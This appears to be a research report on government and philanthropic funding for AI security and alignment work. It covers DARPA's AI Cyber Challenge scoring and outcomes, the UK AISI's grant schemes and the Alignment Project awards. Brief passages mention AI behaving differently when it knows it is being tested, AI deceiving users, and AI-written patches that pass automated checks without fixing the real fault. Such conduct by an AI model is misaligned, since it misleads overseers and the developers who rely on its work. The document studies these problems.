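| A patch that fixes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A proof that the flaw exists | 1 to 2 |
| A judgement on whether another tool's warning is genuine | 0.5 to 1 |
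| A bundle linking the proof, patch and warning for one flaw | −7 to 7 |

The point ranges reflect speed. A submission earned full marks if it arrived immediately and half marks at the deadline, with a steady decline in between. Systems had 12 hours to search a whole codebase, so a correct patch submitted after six hours earned 4.5 of a possible 6 points.

Bundle scoring favored repair more than the first two rows suggest. For a flaw with no outside warning attached, a team earned 2 points for a proof, 6 more for a patch if both were submitted promptly, and another 4 for correctly linking the two. A team that only found the flaw could get 2 of the 12 points available. If any link in a bundle was wrong, the whole bundle's score became negative.

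Inaccurate submissions also reduced a team's score on that challenge. The organisers multiplied the score by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of submissions that were accurate. The loss is negligible at 90% accuracy, about 6% at 50%, and about 13% at 40%. The organisers kept the penalty mild because they wanted to discourage spam without punishing experiments. A volunteer who received one bad patch for every good one would probably mind more than the 6% penalty suggests.

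Zhang and colleagues say the weights reflect what helps a software developer. A patch solves the problem that a proof only demonstrates. Judging a warning is useful but partly subjective. A correct bundle saves a developer the work of matching up reports, but a wrong one wastes the developer's effort. Andrew Carney, who managed the program, gives a related reason in DARPA's podcast episode *AIxCC* (2025), saying that many people were already working on automated discovery and that the gap was in producing patches.

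Events outside the contest support him. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI-written reports have added to maintainers' workload. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed AI submissions overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticised Google for sending them valid bugs with no patches. In both cases, discovery took less effort and the people who had to make the repairs got more work. A contest that paid as much for finding flaws as for fixing them might have made this worse.

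DARPA also changed the rules between rounds in a way that favoured repair. In the semifinal, a team could submit a patch only for a flaw it had itself proved, which hurt systems that were good at fixing flaws but poor at finding them. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from every team.

The weights affected who got paid. The scores below come from Zhang and colleagues, and the final score also includes warnings, bundles and penalties:

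| Team | Proof points | Patch points | Final score | Prize in the final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 | $4 million |
| Trail of Bits | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 | $3 million |
| Theori | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 | $1.5 million |
| Fuzzing Brain | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 | none |
| Shellphish | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 | none |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 | none |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 | none |

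If only proofs had counted, 42-b3yond-6ug would have come second and won $3 million. It finished sixth because a bug in the part of its system that submitted patches left it with almost no points for repair. The penalty for inaccuracy, though mild, cost Theori $1.5 million. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but lost 16.3 of them and dropped to third place. Teams built their systems for these rules and would have built different ones if the scoring weights had been different.

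### The final and its figures

The organisers first held three unscored practice rounds so that they and the teams could find faults. The scored round lasted about 143 hours, during which the teams could not touch their systems. Challenges arrived through GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, and imitated ordinary development. The systems had to search a whole new release in some challenges and check one set of changes in others. The organisers based the scored challenges on 24 projects and planted 63 flaws in them. Most of the flaws were handmade variations on old bugs, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training data.

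ARPA-H's influence shows more in the choice of projects than in the scores. Three of the 24 projects were specifically healthcare software. The organisers planted no flaws in these three, so the systems could only look for real ones, and they found one in a tool that converts medical records between formats. Most of the other projects were general-purpose libraries, which hospitals also depend on, so securing them still serves ARPA-H's health purpose. But the headline results don't measure how well the systems handle medical software.

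The teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced that 70 flaws had been planted and later changed the number to 63, explaining only that the contest's administrator had reviewed the count. The numbers found and patched stayed the same, so the correction raised the success rate from 77% to 86% for finding flaws and from 61% to 68% for patching them. The podcast, published six weeks after the final, still used 70.

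The corrected announcement also wrongly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 identified. The same sentence compares the 68% with 25% at the semifinal, which is also a share of the flaws planted.

Between the contest's two rounds, the share of planted flaws that the systems patched rose from 25% to 68%. The share of flaws they found and then patched rose less, from 68% (15 of 22) to 80% (43 of 54). Most of the improvement in repair therefore came from finding more flaws to repair. The comparison is rough because the rounds used different projects and rules, but it suggests that repair had been limited by how many flaws the systems could find, even though the rules rewarded finding flaws less than fixing them.

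Counts of real flaws, meaning ones nobody had planted, vary more. On the day of the results, DARPA reported 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which teams patched 12. Woeste writes that engineers eventually reproduced 27. The later counts are probably higher because checking continued after the announcement. That checking also showed that some finds were less valuable. One was a bug that Google's testing service had already reported and the project hadn't fixed. Others were not security problems by the project's own standards. The developers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warn users to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so an input that merely causes an error is not a vulnerability. Woeste concludes that such systems should read a project's documentation before reporting anything.

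DARPA's figures for speed and cost attracted attention because they are so low. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average and spent about $152 per competition task. The announcement doesn't define a task, and Kathleen Fisher, then head of DARPA's information office, made a stronger claim in the podcast, calling it "$152 per successful task". Neither version is the price of a repaired flaw. The seven teams used about $355,000 of cloud computing and model credits in the scored round, by Zhang and colleagues' figures, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. This overstates what a single user would pay, because seven systems were doing the same work. Team Atlanta alone used $103,300 and submitted 34 correct bundles containing both a proof and a patch, at about $3,000 apiece, or about twenty times the advertised figure. That may still be good value, since bug bounties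 run from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars and don't usually buy a patch.

### What separated the winners from the rest

Zhang and colleagues had access to the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems. They also had an interest in the results, since they include the leader of Team Atlanta, researchers from the institutions behind Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse, and staff of Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped to organise the contest. Even so, their main finding was that staying running and submitting accurate work mattered more to a system's success than technical sophistication, including their own teams'.

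Team Atlanta beat the runner-up by almost 80% and built most of that lead late in the round. By then, Trail of Bits' system had stopped producing results after the third of seven phases, and Theori's after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. Shellphish used the widest range of techniques, in 53 components, but missed flaws that much simpler tools could catch. Even Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on Apache POI.

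To see how hard the challenges were, Zhang and colleagues tried simple tools on them. A fuzzer, a long-established kind of program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs and checks for crashes, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. For repair, a minimal security agent fixed 31, and Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding assistant, fixed 33. These tests were easier than the contest because the fuzzer ran only on parts of the software known to contain a flaw, and the repair tools received a working proof of each flaw. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied such basic techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

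With language models, the teams' systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed, 14 of them in Java. Many of these needed an input in a complicated format, such as a valid PDF or spreadsheet, which the fuzzer's random changes almost never produce. A model can read the code, identify the required format and write a suitable file. The systems were also good at checking small sets of code changes for new flaws, a promising use for developers who want to review code before accepting it.

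Repair remained less dependable than the headline suggests, because a patch can pass every automatic test and still be wrong. Two reviewers checked the simple tools' patches by hand. Of the patches that had passed all the automatic checks, 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the security agent's were faulty. Some stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on an infinite loop. Others broke something the tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library produced the wrong colours at the edges. Model usage for this experiment cost about $340, while the checking took two person-weeks, an imbalance also found in the Great Refactor's budget.

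The finalists mostly made fewer mistakes than the simple tools, but their accuracy varied widely. Team Atlanta's patches were 84% accurate and Trail of Bits' 79%. Theori's were 32% accurate and Fuzzing Brain's 23%, largely because each team submitted bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Shellphish reached 100%, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to strict filtering and partly to which challenges it happened to patch. A later review, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026), reports that Team Atlanta's researchers examined 630 AI-generated patches and found 20–40% of them semantically incorrect despite passing all automated validation.

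The contest also left out some of the work that real use requires. Every scored project came with automated build instructions and test programs that gave the systems entry points into its code. Preparing both for an unfamiliar project can take an engineer a long time. Because each system combined many techniques and kept incomplete logs, nobody can say with confidence which technique earned which points.

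### From released code to repaired software

All seven teams released their systems within weeks, as the rules required. More than six months later, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The researchers come mostly from Georgia Tech and were presenting their own remedy, so they had a reason to stress the problem, but they document it in detail. The released code still depended on a cloud environment that DARPA had given the teams and shut down after the final. Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Users also couldn't combine the best fuzzer from one system with the best patcher from another, because none of the teams had designed its parts to be separated.

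On their own initiative, Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain published versions of their systems that run without the contest's cloud, and Shellphish wrote a guide to running its system locally. Trail of Bits' version works on a laptop. Cost is another obstacle for volunteers, because a single run without spending controls can cost more than $1,000 an hour.

Chin and colleagues' remedy, OSS-CRS, is a shared framework that lets several systems run on one machine, each with a fixed budget. It can work on any of the more than 1,000 projects already set up for OSS-Fuzz, Google's free testing service. They moved Team Atlanta's system to it and found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. By spring 2026 the team had found 25 flaws in 16 projects, and Woeste reports that maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. The Open Source Security Foundation, an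 industry body within the Linux Foundation, accepted the framework as an early-stage project, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Notes Quarter of Growth with New Members* (2026).

The final scores were a poor guide to which systems would be useful afterwards. Fuzzing Brain won nothing in the final but has the best published record since. Its *Impact at a Glance* claims 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. 42-b3yond-6ug, which had fared badly under the rules, reports 12 flaws in or around the Linux kernel and 10 in other software. Both counts come from the teams themselves.

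The integration prizes paid for some of this work. DARPA had said it would release the $1.4 million in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 a team. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when the scheme ended in March, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and Redis, and the government had paid out $830,000. That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, so DARPA apparently paid one step for each. If so, a team would have reached its limit at 20 vulnerabilities, and DARPA would have spent the full amount only if all seven teams had reached theirs. The unspent $570,000 does not necessarily mean that DARPA lost interest.

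DARPA had said the money was for integrating AIxCC technology into critical software, but it seems to have paid the original teams to find more flaws by running their own systems on other people's code. Maintainers benefit from that, and many accepted the patches, but they did not necessarily adopt the tools. Money labelled for adoption made up 2.7% of all prizes paid.

General-purpose AI may matter more to the systems' future than their packaging. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Code repaired slightly more flaws than the purpose-built agent, despite having no special knowledge of security. It ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a February 2025 model now several generations old. Newer models would very likely do better, but this comparison can't show whether one alone would beat the systems that won in 2025, which also call commercial models and would improve with them. A developer would still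 need software around the model to reproduce each crash, test each patch and keep costs under control, which is where most of the finalists failed.

### What DARPA funded next

In 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced AI Forge, a research program on AI for national security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works with AI companies on testing, is also involved. AI Forge studies AI systems themselves, whereas AIxCC used AI to protect other software. The NSF announcement lists three areas: making AI systems' behaviour understandable to their operators, keeping that behaviour within limits that people can verify, and making the systems withstand deliberate attack. Of the six categories, AIxCC belongs to cyber defence, while AI Forge belongs mainly to alignment and oversight research, with some work on securing AI systems.

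DARPA runs many programs at once and the contest had reached its planned end, so this does not show that DARPA is losing interest in automated patching. The argument for AI Forge is also much the same as the one for repairing free software. NSF says important national security problems get too little research because they have no immediate commercial use.

AI Forge will fund researchers differently from the AI Cyber Challenge, where DARPA could define a successful patch and let anyone compete to produce one. For AI Forge, DARPA and its partners consulted AI companies and officials from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies, then drew up 15 research challenges, which they plan to revise every six months. University-led teams will propose projects, and a forum of universities, companies and government representatives will fund and manage them. NSF gave no budget for the program or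 any of its three areas. It asked universities to describe by 22 June what they could contribute, and planned to launch the forum in the summer, with a nonprofit administering it.

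## The UK AI Security Institute's three grant schemes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), like AI Forge, mostly pays for research on AI systems themselves. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and its staff test advanced AI models and advise governments on the risks. Between May 2024 and July 2025, it announced three grant schemes for outside researchers. The Systemic AI Safety Grants were for research on protecting society as AI spreads, the Challenge Fund covered four areas of AI safety and security, and the Alignment Project was for alignment research.

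One institute ran all three schemes, so differences between them should reveal more about a funder's preferences than differences between, say, DARPA and IFP. The comparison is still imperfect. The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, after the first call and before the other two. Companies, charities and other governments also supplied much of the money for the Alignment Project.

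### Systemic AI Safety Grants

AISI announced its first scheme at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Grants*, an AISI overview from mid-2025, gives the scheme's aims as understanding the risks that arise when many organisations depend on AI, finding ways to keep AI safe at scale, and getting researchers, policymakers and companies to work together. Even a system that works well in tests can do harm once it is widely used. If every hospital in a region uses the same model, for example, one error can affect all of them, and staff who have stopped checking its advice may not notice.

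AISI received over 300 applications from universities, businesses and nonprofits, according to *Strengthening AI Resilience*, its announcement of the results. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the assessment. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82 applications. A panel led by Siân John of the security company NCC Group then judged these on merit and potential impact, and AISI chose the final 20.

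At most 6.7% of applications therefore succeeded. The outside reviewers rejected nearly three-quarters of all applications, and the panel and AISI then turned down three-quarters of the rest. AISI could choose only among proposals that others had already judged to be good research, so the awards reflect their standards as well as AISI's priorities.

Each of the 20 projects received up to £200,000, so the total was at most £4 million. *UK AISI Awards 20 Systemic AI Safety Grants*, published by the funding-listings website Granted AI, also puts the total at about £4 million. Either nearly every project received the maximum, or Granted AI multiplied the maximum by 20. Granted AI puts the whole fund at £8.5 million, which would have left more than half for later awards. It describes the first awards as 12-month seed grants, with much larger ones to follow for the most promising findings. A second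 phase would show what AISI valued after seeing results, but it is unclear whether one took place.

AISI published the titles of all 20 projects and a short description of the themes they cover. Sorted into the six categories, they look like this:

| Category | Projects | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional and societal resilience | 13 | AI in hospitals, courts, finance, vehicles, hazardous industries, workplaces and public services; accountability; learning from AI incidents; disinformation during emergencies; privacy |
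| Alignment and oversight research | 4 | How AI agents compete and cooperate; how AI should make hard choices |
| Securing and verifying AI systems | 2 | AI agents that operate computers; confidential use of AI models |
| Epistemic and coordination tools | 1 | AI agents that help people judge information |
| Cyber defence | 0 | |
| Biological defence | 0 | |

Some of these placements are debatable. The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation during security incidents could count as epistemic work, although it seems to be more about the danger of public disorder than about ways of judging what is true. Two projects on privacy, one about wearable devices and one about models that can work out where a photograph was taken, fit resilience only loosely. A University of Leeds project on cooperation between AI agents in telecoms networks could move from alignment to resilience. Resilience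 would remain the largest category however these projects were classified.

Only one of the 20 projects clearly builds an AI tool for defence. A team from Oxford, McGill University and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, is developing AI agents that check information, a theme AISI describes as helping users assess whether content is reliable. The University of Edinburgh's "Artificial intelligence Enabled Guide for Investment Strategies" also sounds like an AI tool, but its title doesn't show what it would defend. The other 18 study the risks of AI in use or try to make it safer. Several of these focus on the people around AI systems, and AISI mentions research on how automation affects operators' skills, and training for union members in the risks of AI. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham is studying how to investigate AI incidents and learn from them.

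The call was about resilience, so the 13 resilience projects mostly confirm that AISI funded what it had advertised. The four alignment projects reveal more about AISI's priorities because they are further from the call. One is "AI and Hard Choices", from the roboticist Nick Hawes and the philosopher Ruth Chang at Oxford. Chang argues that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good, as when someone chooses between two very different careers. An AI system that gives every option a score can't represent this, because one score must be higher or the two must be equal. AISI funded a project this theoretical through a scheme about hospitals and power grids, so it may have wanted to fund alignment research before it had a scheme for it.

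Universities lead 17 of the 20 projects. The other three are led by the Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive's research centre, and Newton's Tree, a health technology company. Businesses could apply, but without knowing how many did, we can't infer from the single business-led project that AISI preferred academics.

### The Challenge Fund

AISI's second scheme opened on 5 March 2025 with £5 million, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. At £50,000 to £200,000 per project, that would pay for between 25 and 100 grants. Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund* lists four priority areas:

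- Safeguards, which stop people from misusing a model.
- Control, which limits the harm an AI system can do even if it is not trustworthy.
- Alignment, which aims to make the system trustworthy in the first place.
- Societal resilience, the subject of the earlier grants.

AISI did not set a separate budget for each of the four areas, and the people who launched the fund emphasised different ones. Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, talked about protecting critical infrastructure and removing barriers to AI adoption. Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, called alignment and human oversight two of the key open questions in technical AI safety. The call fit both descriptions and also welcomed good proposals outside the four areas, so it is a weak guide to what AISI wanted most.

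In its official call, *AISI Challenge Fund*, the institute asked for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". This applies the argument about market gaps to each applicant. A project that a company or another funder would have paid for should lose to a less impressive one with no other source of funding. Only academic institutions, research bodies and nonprofits could apply.

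Applicants first sent an expression of interest. Shortlisted applicants then worked on a full application with a "research sponsor" from AISI. This probably improved the proposals, but it also means AISI helped write some of what it later judged. Final applications may have been stronger in some areas simply because AISI's staff had expertise in them.

AISI gave two accounts of its decision times and payment terms. In the official call, it allowed up to 12 weeks for each of its two decisions and planned to pay after the project ended and AISI had approved a final report. In *Grants*, it promised the first decision within 2–4 weeks and the second within four, with monthly payments once researchers had reported on agreed milestones. Either way, recipients would normally have to spend their own money first. A university can usually wait to be reimbursed, but a small nonprofit may not be able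 to. Under the official call's terms, more than a year could pass between an award and any payment.

There appears to be no public list of recipients. The government advertised the fund twice on its contracts register, in March (Contracts Finder, 2025) and in July, but neither notice names a recipient. Both give 1 August 2025 as the closing date. The register uses the same standard wording for a closed notice whether officials are still considering applicants or nobody suitable applied. Granted AI reports that AISI finished reviewing a first round, so it may well have made awards, but their number and subjects are unknown. Nobody outside government can therefore tell how AISI divided its money when alignment and resilience competed for the same £5 million, which would have been the best evidence of its priorities in any of the three schemes.

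### What the Alignment Project asked for

On 30 July 2025, two days before the Challenge Fund closed, AISI opened the Alignment Project. It covered alignment and control, two of the Challenge Fund's four areas, and offered up to £1 million per project, five times the Challenge Fund's maximum. Start-ups and independent researchers could apply, as well as universities and nonprofits. AISI didn't present the new fund as a replacement, but it was a much better option for researchers in those two areas.

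The fund began with £15 million (about $20 million) from a coalition that included the UK and Canadian governments, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared this sum with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gave to technical alignment and oversight in 2024. The fund was still much smaller than Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency.

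AISI organised its research questions by academic discipline, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most experimental, so that people who had never worked on AI safety could find problems they already knew how to approach. For example, economists have models of how to get useful information from someone who has a reason to mislead, and AISI asked whether these could be adapted for an AI system that may be trying to deceive its users.

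The Alignment Project introduced the list on LessWrong, a forum that many AI safety researchers read, and explained that it had deliberately chosen areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". The list therefore ranks areas by neglect rather than importance. Suppose a fund thinks that research area X deserves £50 million a year and area Y £10 million, while others already spend £48 million on X and £1 million on Y. Y is short by £9 million and X by only £2 million, so a fund looking for underrated areas would list Y and could leave out X, even though X is five times as important. The NIH studies' lists of underfunded diseases likewise ranked diseases by funding shortfall rather than burden.

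An area missing from AISI's list may therefore be one that AISI considers unimportant, or one it considers so important that plenty of people already work on it. Readers who treat the list as a ranking of importance will tend to underestimate the second kind. The claim that the listed areas are neglected is also hard to check, because it depends on AISI's opinion of how much attention each area deserves, and AISI's introduction gave no figures for others' spending.

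AISI also warned readers not to treat the amount of detail about a research area as a sign of its importance. It described some areas in far more detail than others, especially scalable oversight, which looks for ways that people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as having two AI systems debate while a person judges. AISI wrote that the extra detail mostly reflected what its own teams and collaborators had worked on. Even so, a researcher with a detailed description of a problem can write a more fitting proposal than one with only a heading, so the list could have unintentionally drawn more good applications in AISI's own specialities.

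How neglected a subject was mattered less when AISI assessed applications. Its *How to apply* listed five criteria: whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team and its budget were likely to deliver. None of them covered how many other people were working on the problem. AISI said it particularly welcomed proposals in its priority areas, so a neglected subject could earn some credit for relevance, but it also accepted work outside them.

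### From 800 applications to 60 awards

Applications closed on 10 September 2025, six weeks after the fund opened. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI assessed each application against the five criteria and shortlisted 101. If it kept to its published timetable, it rejected seven in eight applicants within a week, on the basis of short expressions of interest.

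Shortlisted applicants had four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with an AISI research sponsor. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and AISI kept the sponsors off the final panel. Each funder in the coalition could also score applications by its own criteria, so a project might have received money because one backer particularly liked it. AISI's announcement has no breakdown of who paid for what.

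According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the first awards date from 20 February 2026 and the 60 projects are in eight countries. At most 7.5% of applicants succeeded, but 59% of shortlisted applicants did.

AISI says the awards span mathematics, learning theory, economics, cognitive science and other fields. It described three of them in its announcement, and some of the other recipients have described their own. Six of the 60 give an idea of the range:

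| Project or subject | Recipients | Main field |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | LawZero | Machine learning |
| Mechanism and information design | Researchers at Yale and MIT | Economics |
| Predictable training of AI models | Researchers at Stanford | Physics and machine learning |
| A Mathematical Model of Misalignment | Researchers at Stanford | Mathematics |
| (Mis)aligned Preferences | Researchers at Stanford | Statistics |
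| Models that notice when someone is testing them | ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Experimental machine learning |

Six projects are too few to show how AISI divided the money between fields, especially since AISI picked three of them to illustrate variety. All six study AI itself and count as alignment and oversight research.

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system meant to be safe by design. One component tracks the source and reliability of information from the web, so that the model learns to separate facts from opinions. A second component proposes hypotheses and a third checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, because a system without goals of its own has less reason to deceive anyone. Bengio also sits on the Alignment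 Project's advisory board, and AISI has not said how it handled that conflict of interest.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a more theoretical project, which aims to apply mechanism design to AI systems. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules, such as those of an auction, so that people who follow their own interests still produce a good result. Bergemann, Morris and their colleagues will model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. They will also study "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers. Employers can't make workers forget a conversation, so this control may offer ways of influencing behaviour that economists have never had to consider.

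Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can fit the training data about equally well, and it is hard to predict which one today's optimisers will find. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose results follow a known probability distribution. The project will test it on larger models and study whether developers could use this predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones.

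Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more funded projects. Ben Van Roy will build a general mathematical model of how training could produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous system. John Duchi, working with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, leads a study of what data an AI agent needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

The ELLIS Institute in Germany will study whether models can tell when they are being tested, because a model that can tell might behave well only during the test. The grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years, which would be at most £100,000 per researcher per year if the grant is within the fund's usual maximum of £1 million.

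### OpenAI's money and the £27 million

The fund grew from £15 million at its launch to £27 million by its first awards. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the £12 million increase, and Microsoft, an Australian government department and three other organisations also joined. OpenAI's contribution was larger than the Challenge Fund's entire budget, and also larger than the most AISI can have spent on its 20 Systemic Safety grants.

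OpenAI has an obvious stake in research that might find faults with its products or support regulating them. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its money would not influence how AISI selected projects, and would only let AISI fund more of those it had already vetted. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant. The timing partly supports OpenAI's account, because full applications were due four months before it announced its contribution. It could hardly have shaped the call, though it could have seen the shortlist. OpenAI also gave a reason for paying outsiders that resembles AISI's argument about neglect. It said it wanted research that would still be useful if today's main methods failed on more capable systems, and ideas that might not fit any one company's plans.

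The extra money probably raised the number of successful applicants. If the 60 awards used the whole £27 million, they averaged £450,000, and the original £15 million would have paid for only about 33 of them. The success rate would then have been about 4% instead of 7.5%, with the same applicants, reviewers and criteria. On that estimate, about 27 projects got grants only because donors added money later, even if AISI had wanted to fund them from the start.

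It is unclear whether AISI awarded the full £27 million. In February 2026, both AISI and the government described the money as "available". In June, AISI still called the Alignment Project a fund of that size. By August, AISI had written on the project's website that "over £27 million were awarded to over 60 projects". AISI may have added a few grants after February, or it may have described the budget loosely. If it kept some of the money back, the average award was below £450,000. The total may also include computing credits, which AISI offers alongside cash.

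Researchers receive their grants gradually after the award. AISI normally pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, and only after researchers have reported on their milestones. It also planned to pay Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears. Researchers who started a two-year project in early 2026 would still be waiting for most of their grant that August.

### How the schemes compare

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
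|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Announced May 2024 | Opened March 2025 | Opened July 2025 |
| Budget | £8.5 million, according to Granted AI | £5 million | £15 million, later £27 million |
| Size of awards | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1 million |
| Applications | Over 300 | Unknown | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Unknown | 101 |
| Awards | 20 | Unknown | 60 |
| Success rate | At most 6.7% | Unknown | At most 7.5% |
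| Average award | At most £200,000 | Unknown | About £450,000 if AISI awarded the full budget |

The Alignment Project had almost seven times the most that the Systemic Safety grants could have paid out, but applicants to the two schemes had nearly the same chance of success. Its larger budget attracted more applicants and paid for larger awards. Judged by success rates alone, the two subjects would seem equally important to AISI.

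The Alignment Project's first stage was more selective, however. AISI let only an eighth of applicants through, and most of them won grants. The Systemic Safety reviewers let more than a quarter through, then rejected most of them at the second stage. Alignment Project applicants therefore depended much more on a short first document, and AISI avoided asking hundreds of people to write full proposals it could not fund.

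AISI's later and much larger scheme, the Alignment Project, funds only alignment, which suggests that AISI came to care more about alignment than about resilience. Even without the £12 million from new partners, the project had three times the budget of the Challenge Fund, which had to cover four areas. But the original £15 million also came from a coalition, and AISI has not said how much of it was British public money. An AI company has more reason to pay for alignment research than for a study of how local councils adopt AI, so alignment funding may have grown faster partly because it was easier to find partners for it. Costs also differ, since experiments on large models require computing power that interviews with hospital staff don't.

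None of the three schemes was designed to fund AI that patches software or detects pathogens. AISI's mission is to help governments understand the safety of advanced AI, and other parts of the British state are responsible for hospitals' networks and public health. AISI's lack of focus on AI as a defensive tool is therefore weak evidence of how highly the government values such tools.

### The second round that did not open

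When AISI announced the 60 awards in February 2026, it promised that applications for the next round would open that summer, and the government's press release gave the same date. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still had a notice that applications should reopen in summer 2026. By August, AISI had instead posted a statement on the Alignment Project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", without giving a reason.

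AISI may have run out of money. If it had awarded all £27 million in the first round, it would have needed new contributions for a second. But AISI promised the second round on the same day it announced the first awards, when it must have known roughly what they would cost, so it must have had some money left or expected to raise more. If it expected to raise more, a donor may have failed to contribute or given the money elsewhere.

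The fund also lost some of the people it depended on. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was leaving for family reasons and would start a nonprofit for alignment research. In June, *Import AI 461* (Clark, 2026) reported that researchers from AISI's alignment team had joined with Timaeus, a start-up that works on alignment theory, to found a nonprofit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Departures like these would hurt the Alignment Project more than an ordinary grant scheme, because AISI's researchers spent four weeks helping each shortlisted applicant and offered support throughout the funded projects. A second round of the same size would have needed sponsors for about a hundred more proposals. The departures are a plausible explanation for the decision, but no public statement seems to connect the two.

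The founders of Resolution doubt that alignment research will be ready before superintelligent AI is. They argue that experiments at AI companies are unlikely to give people confidence, before anyone trains such a system, that it will behave well. They plan to pursue several theoretical and experimental approaches at once and to automate much of the research. The single grant reported in Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* is more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget, at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. The loss of the second round therefore doesn't show that funders in general were losing interest in alignment. But it leaves fewer opportunities for the economists, statisticians and physicists AISI had tried to attract, unless they want to join a new organisation.

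AISI still expects to run "further academic grant programs", but it has not named a successor to the Alignment Project or given a subject or budget for one. If "academic" means only universities can apply, the next scheme would exclude start-ups, independent researchers and nonprofits such as LawZero, all eligible for the first round.

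## The Future of Life Foundation's fellowship on AI for human reasoning

In July 2025, about 30 people began the Future of Life Foundation's fellowship, which paid them $25,000–$50,000 each to build AI tools for human judgement and cooperation. Such epistemic and coordination tools dominate Forethought's list, but IFP added them to its own call only in 2026. The Alignment Project, which opened in the same month as the fellowship, offered up to £1 million for each study of AI systems.

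The nonprofit Future of Life Foundation (FLF) ran the fellowship, but its mission is much broader. According to its profile on a donation website, *Future of Life Foundation*, it aims to steer powerful technologies, including AI, nuclear technology and synthetic biology, away from extreme risks, partly by developing and supporting institutions that work on those risks. It is easily confused with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that makes grants, educates the public and lobbies governments about similar risks.

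### Why better judgement might avert a catastrophe

The Future of Life Foundation (FLF) thinks AI for human reasoning could be "decisive in averting existential risk". Its *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning*, the post that launched the program, argues that AI will bring high stakes and rapid change, so leaders may misunderstand their situation or fail to act together. Better tools could help people follow events, make decisions they stand behind, and coordinate. FLF expects such tools to matter under both gradual and sudden AI progress.

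How much AI for human reasoning could help prevent a catastrophe depends largely on whether the catastrophe would come from confusion or from conflicting interests. Suppose two AI companies must each choose whether to race or slow down. Each values both slowing at 4, racing alone at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing alone at 0. If a company thinks the other will slow with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* to it and racing is worth 2 + *p*. Slowing is better if *p* is above two-thirds, so a tool that gave each company good evidence of the other's intentions could end the race.

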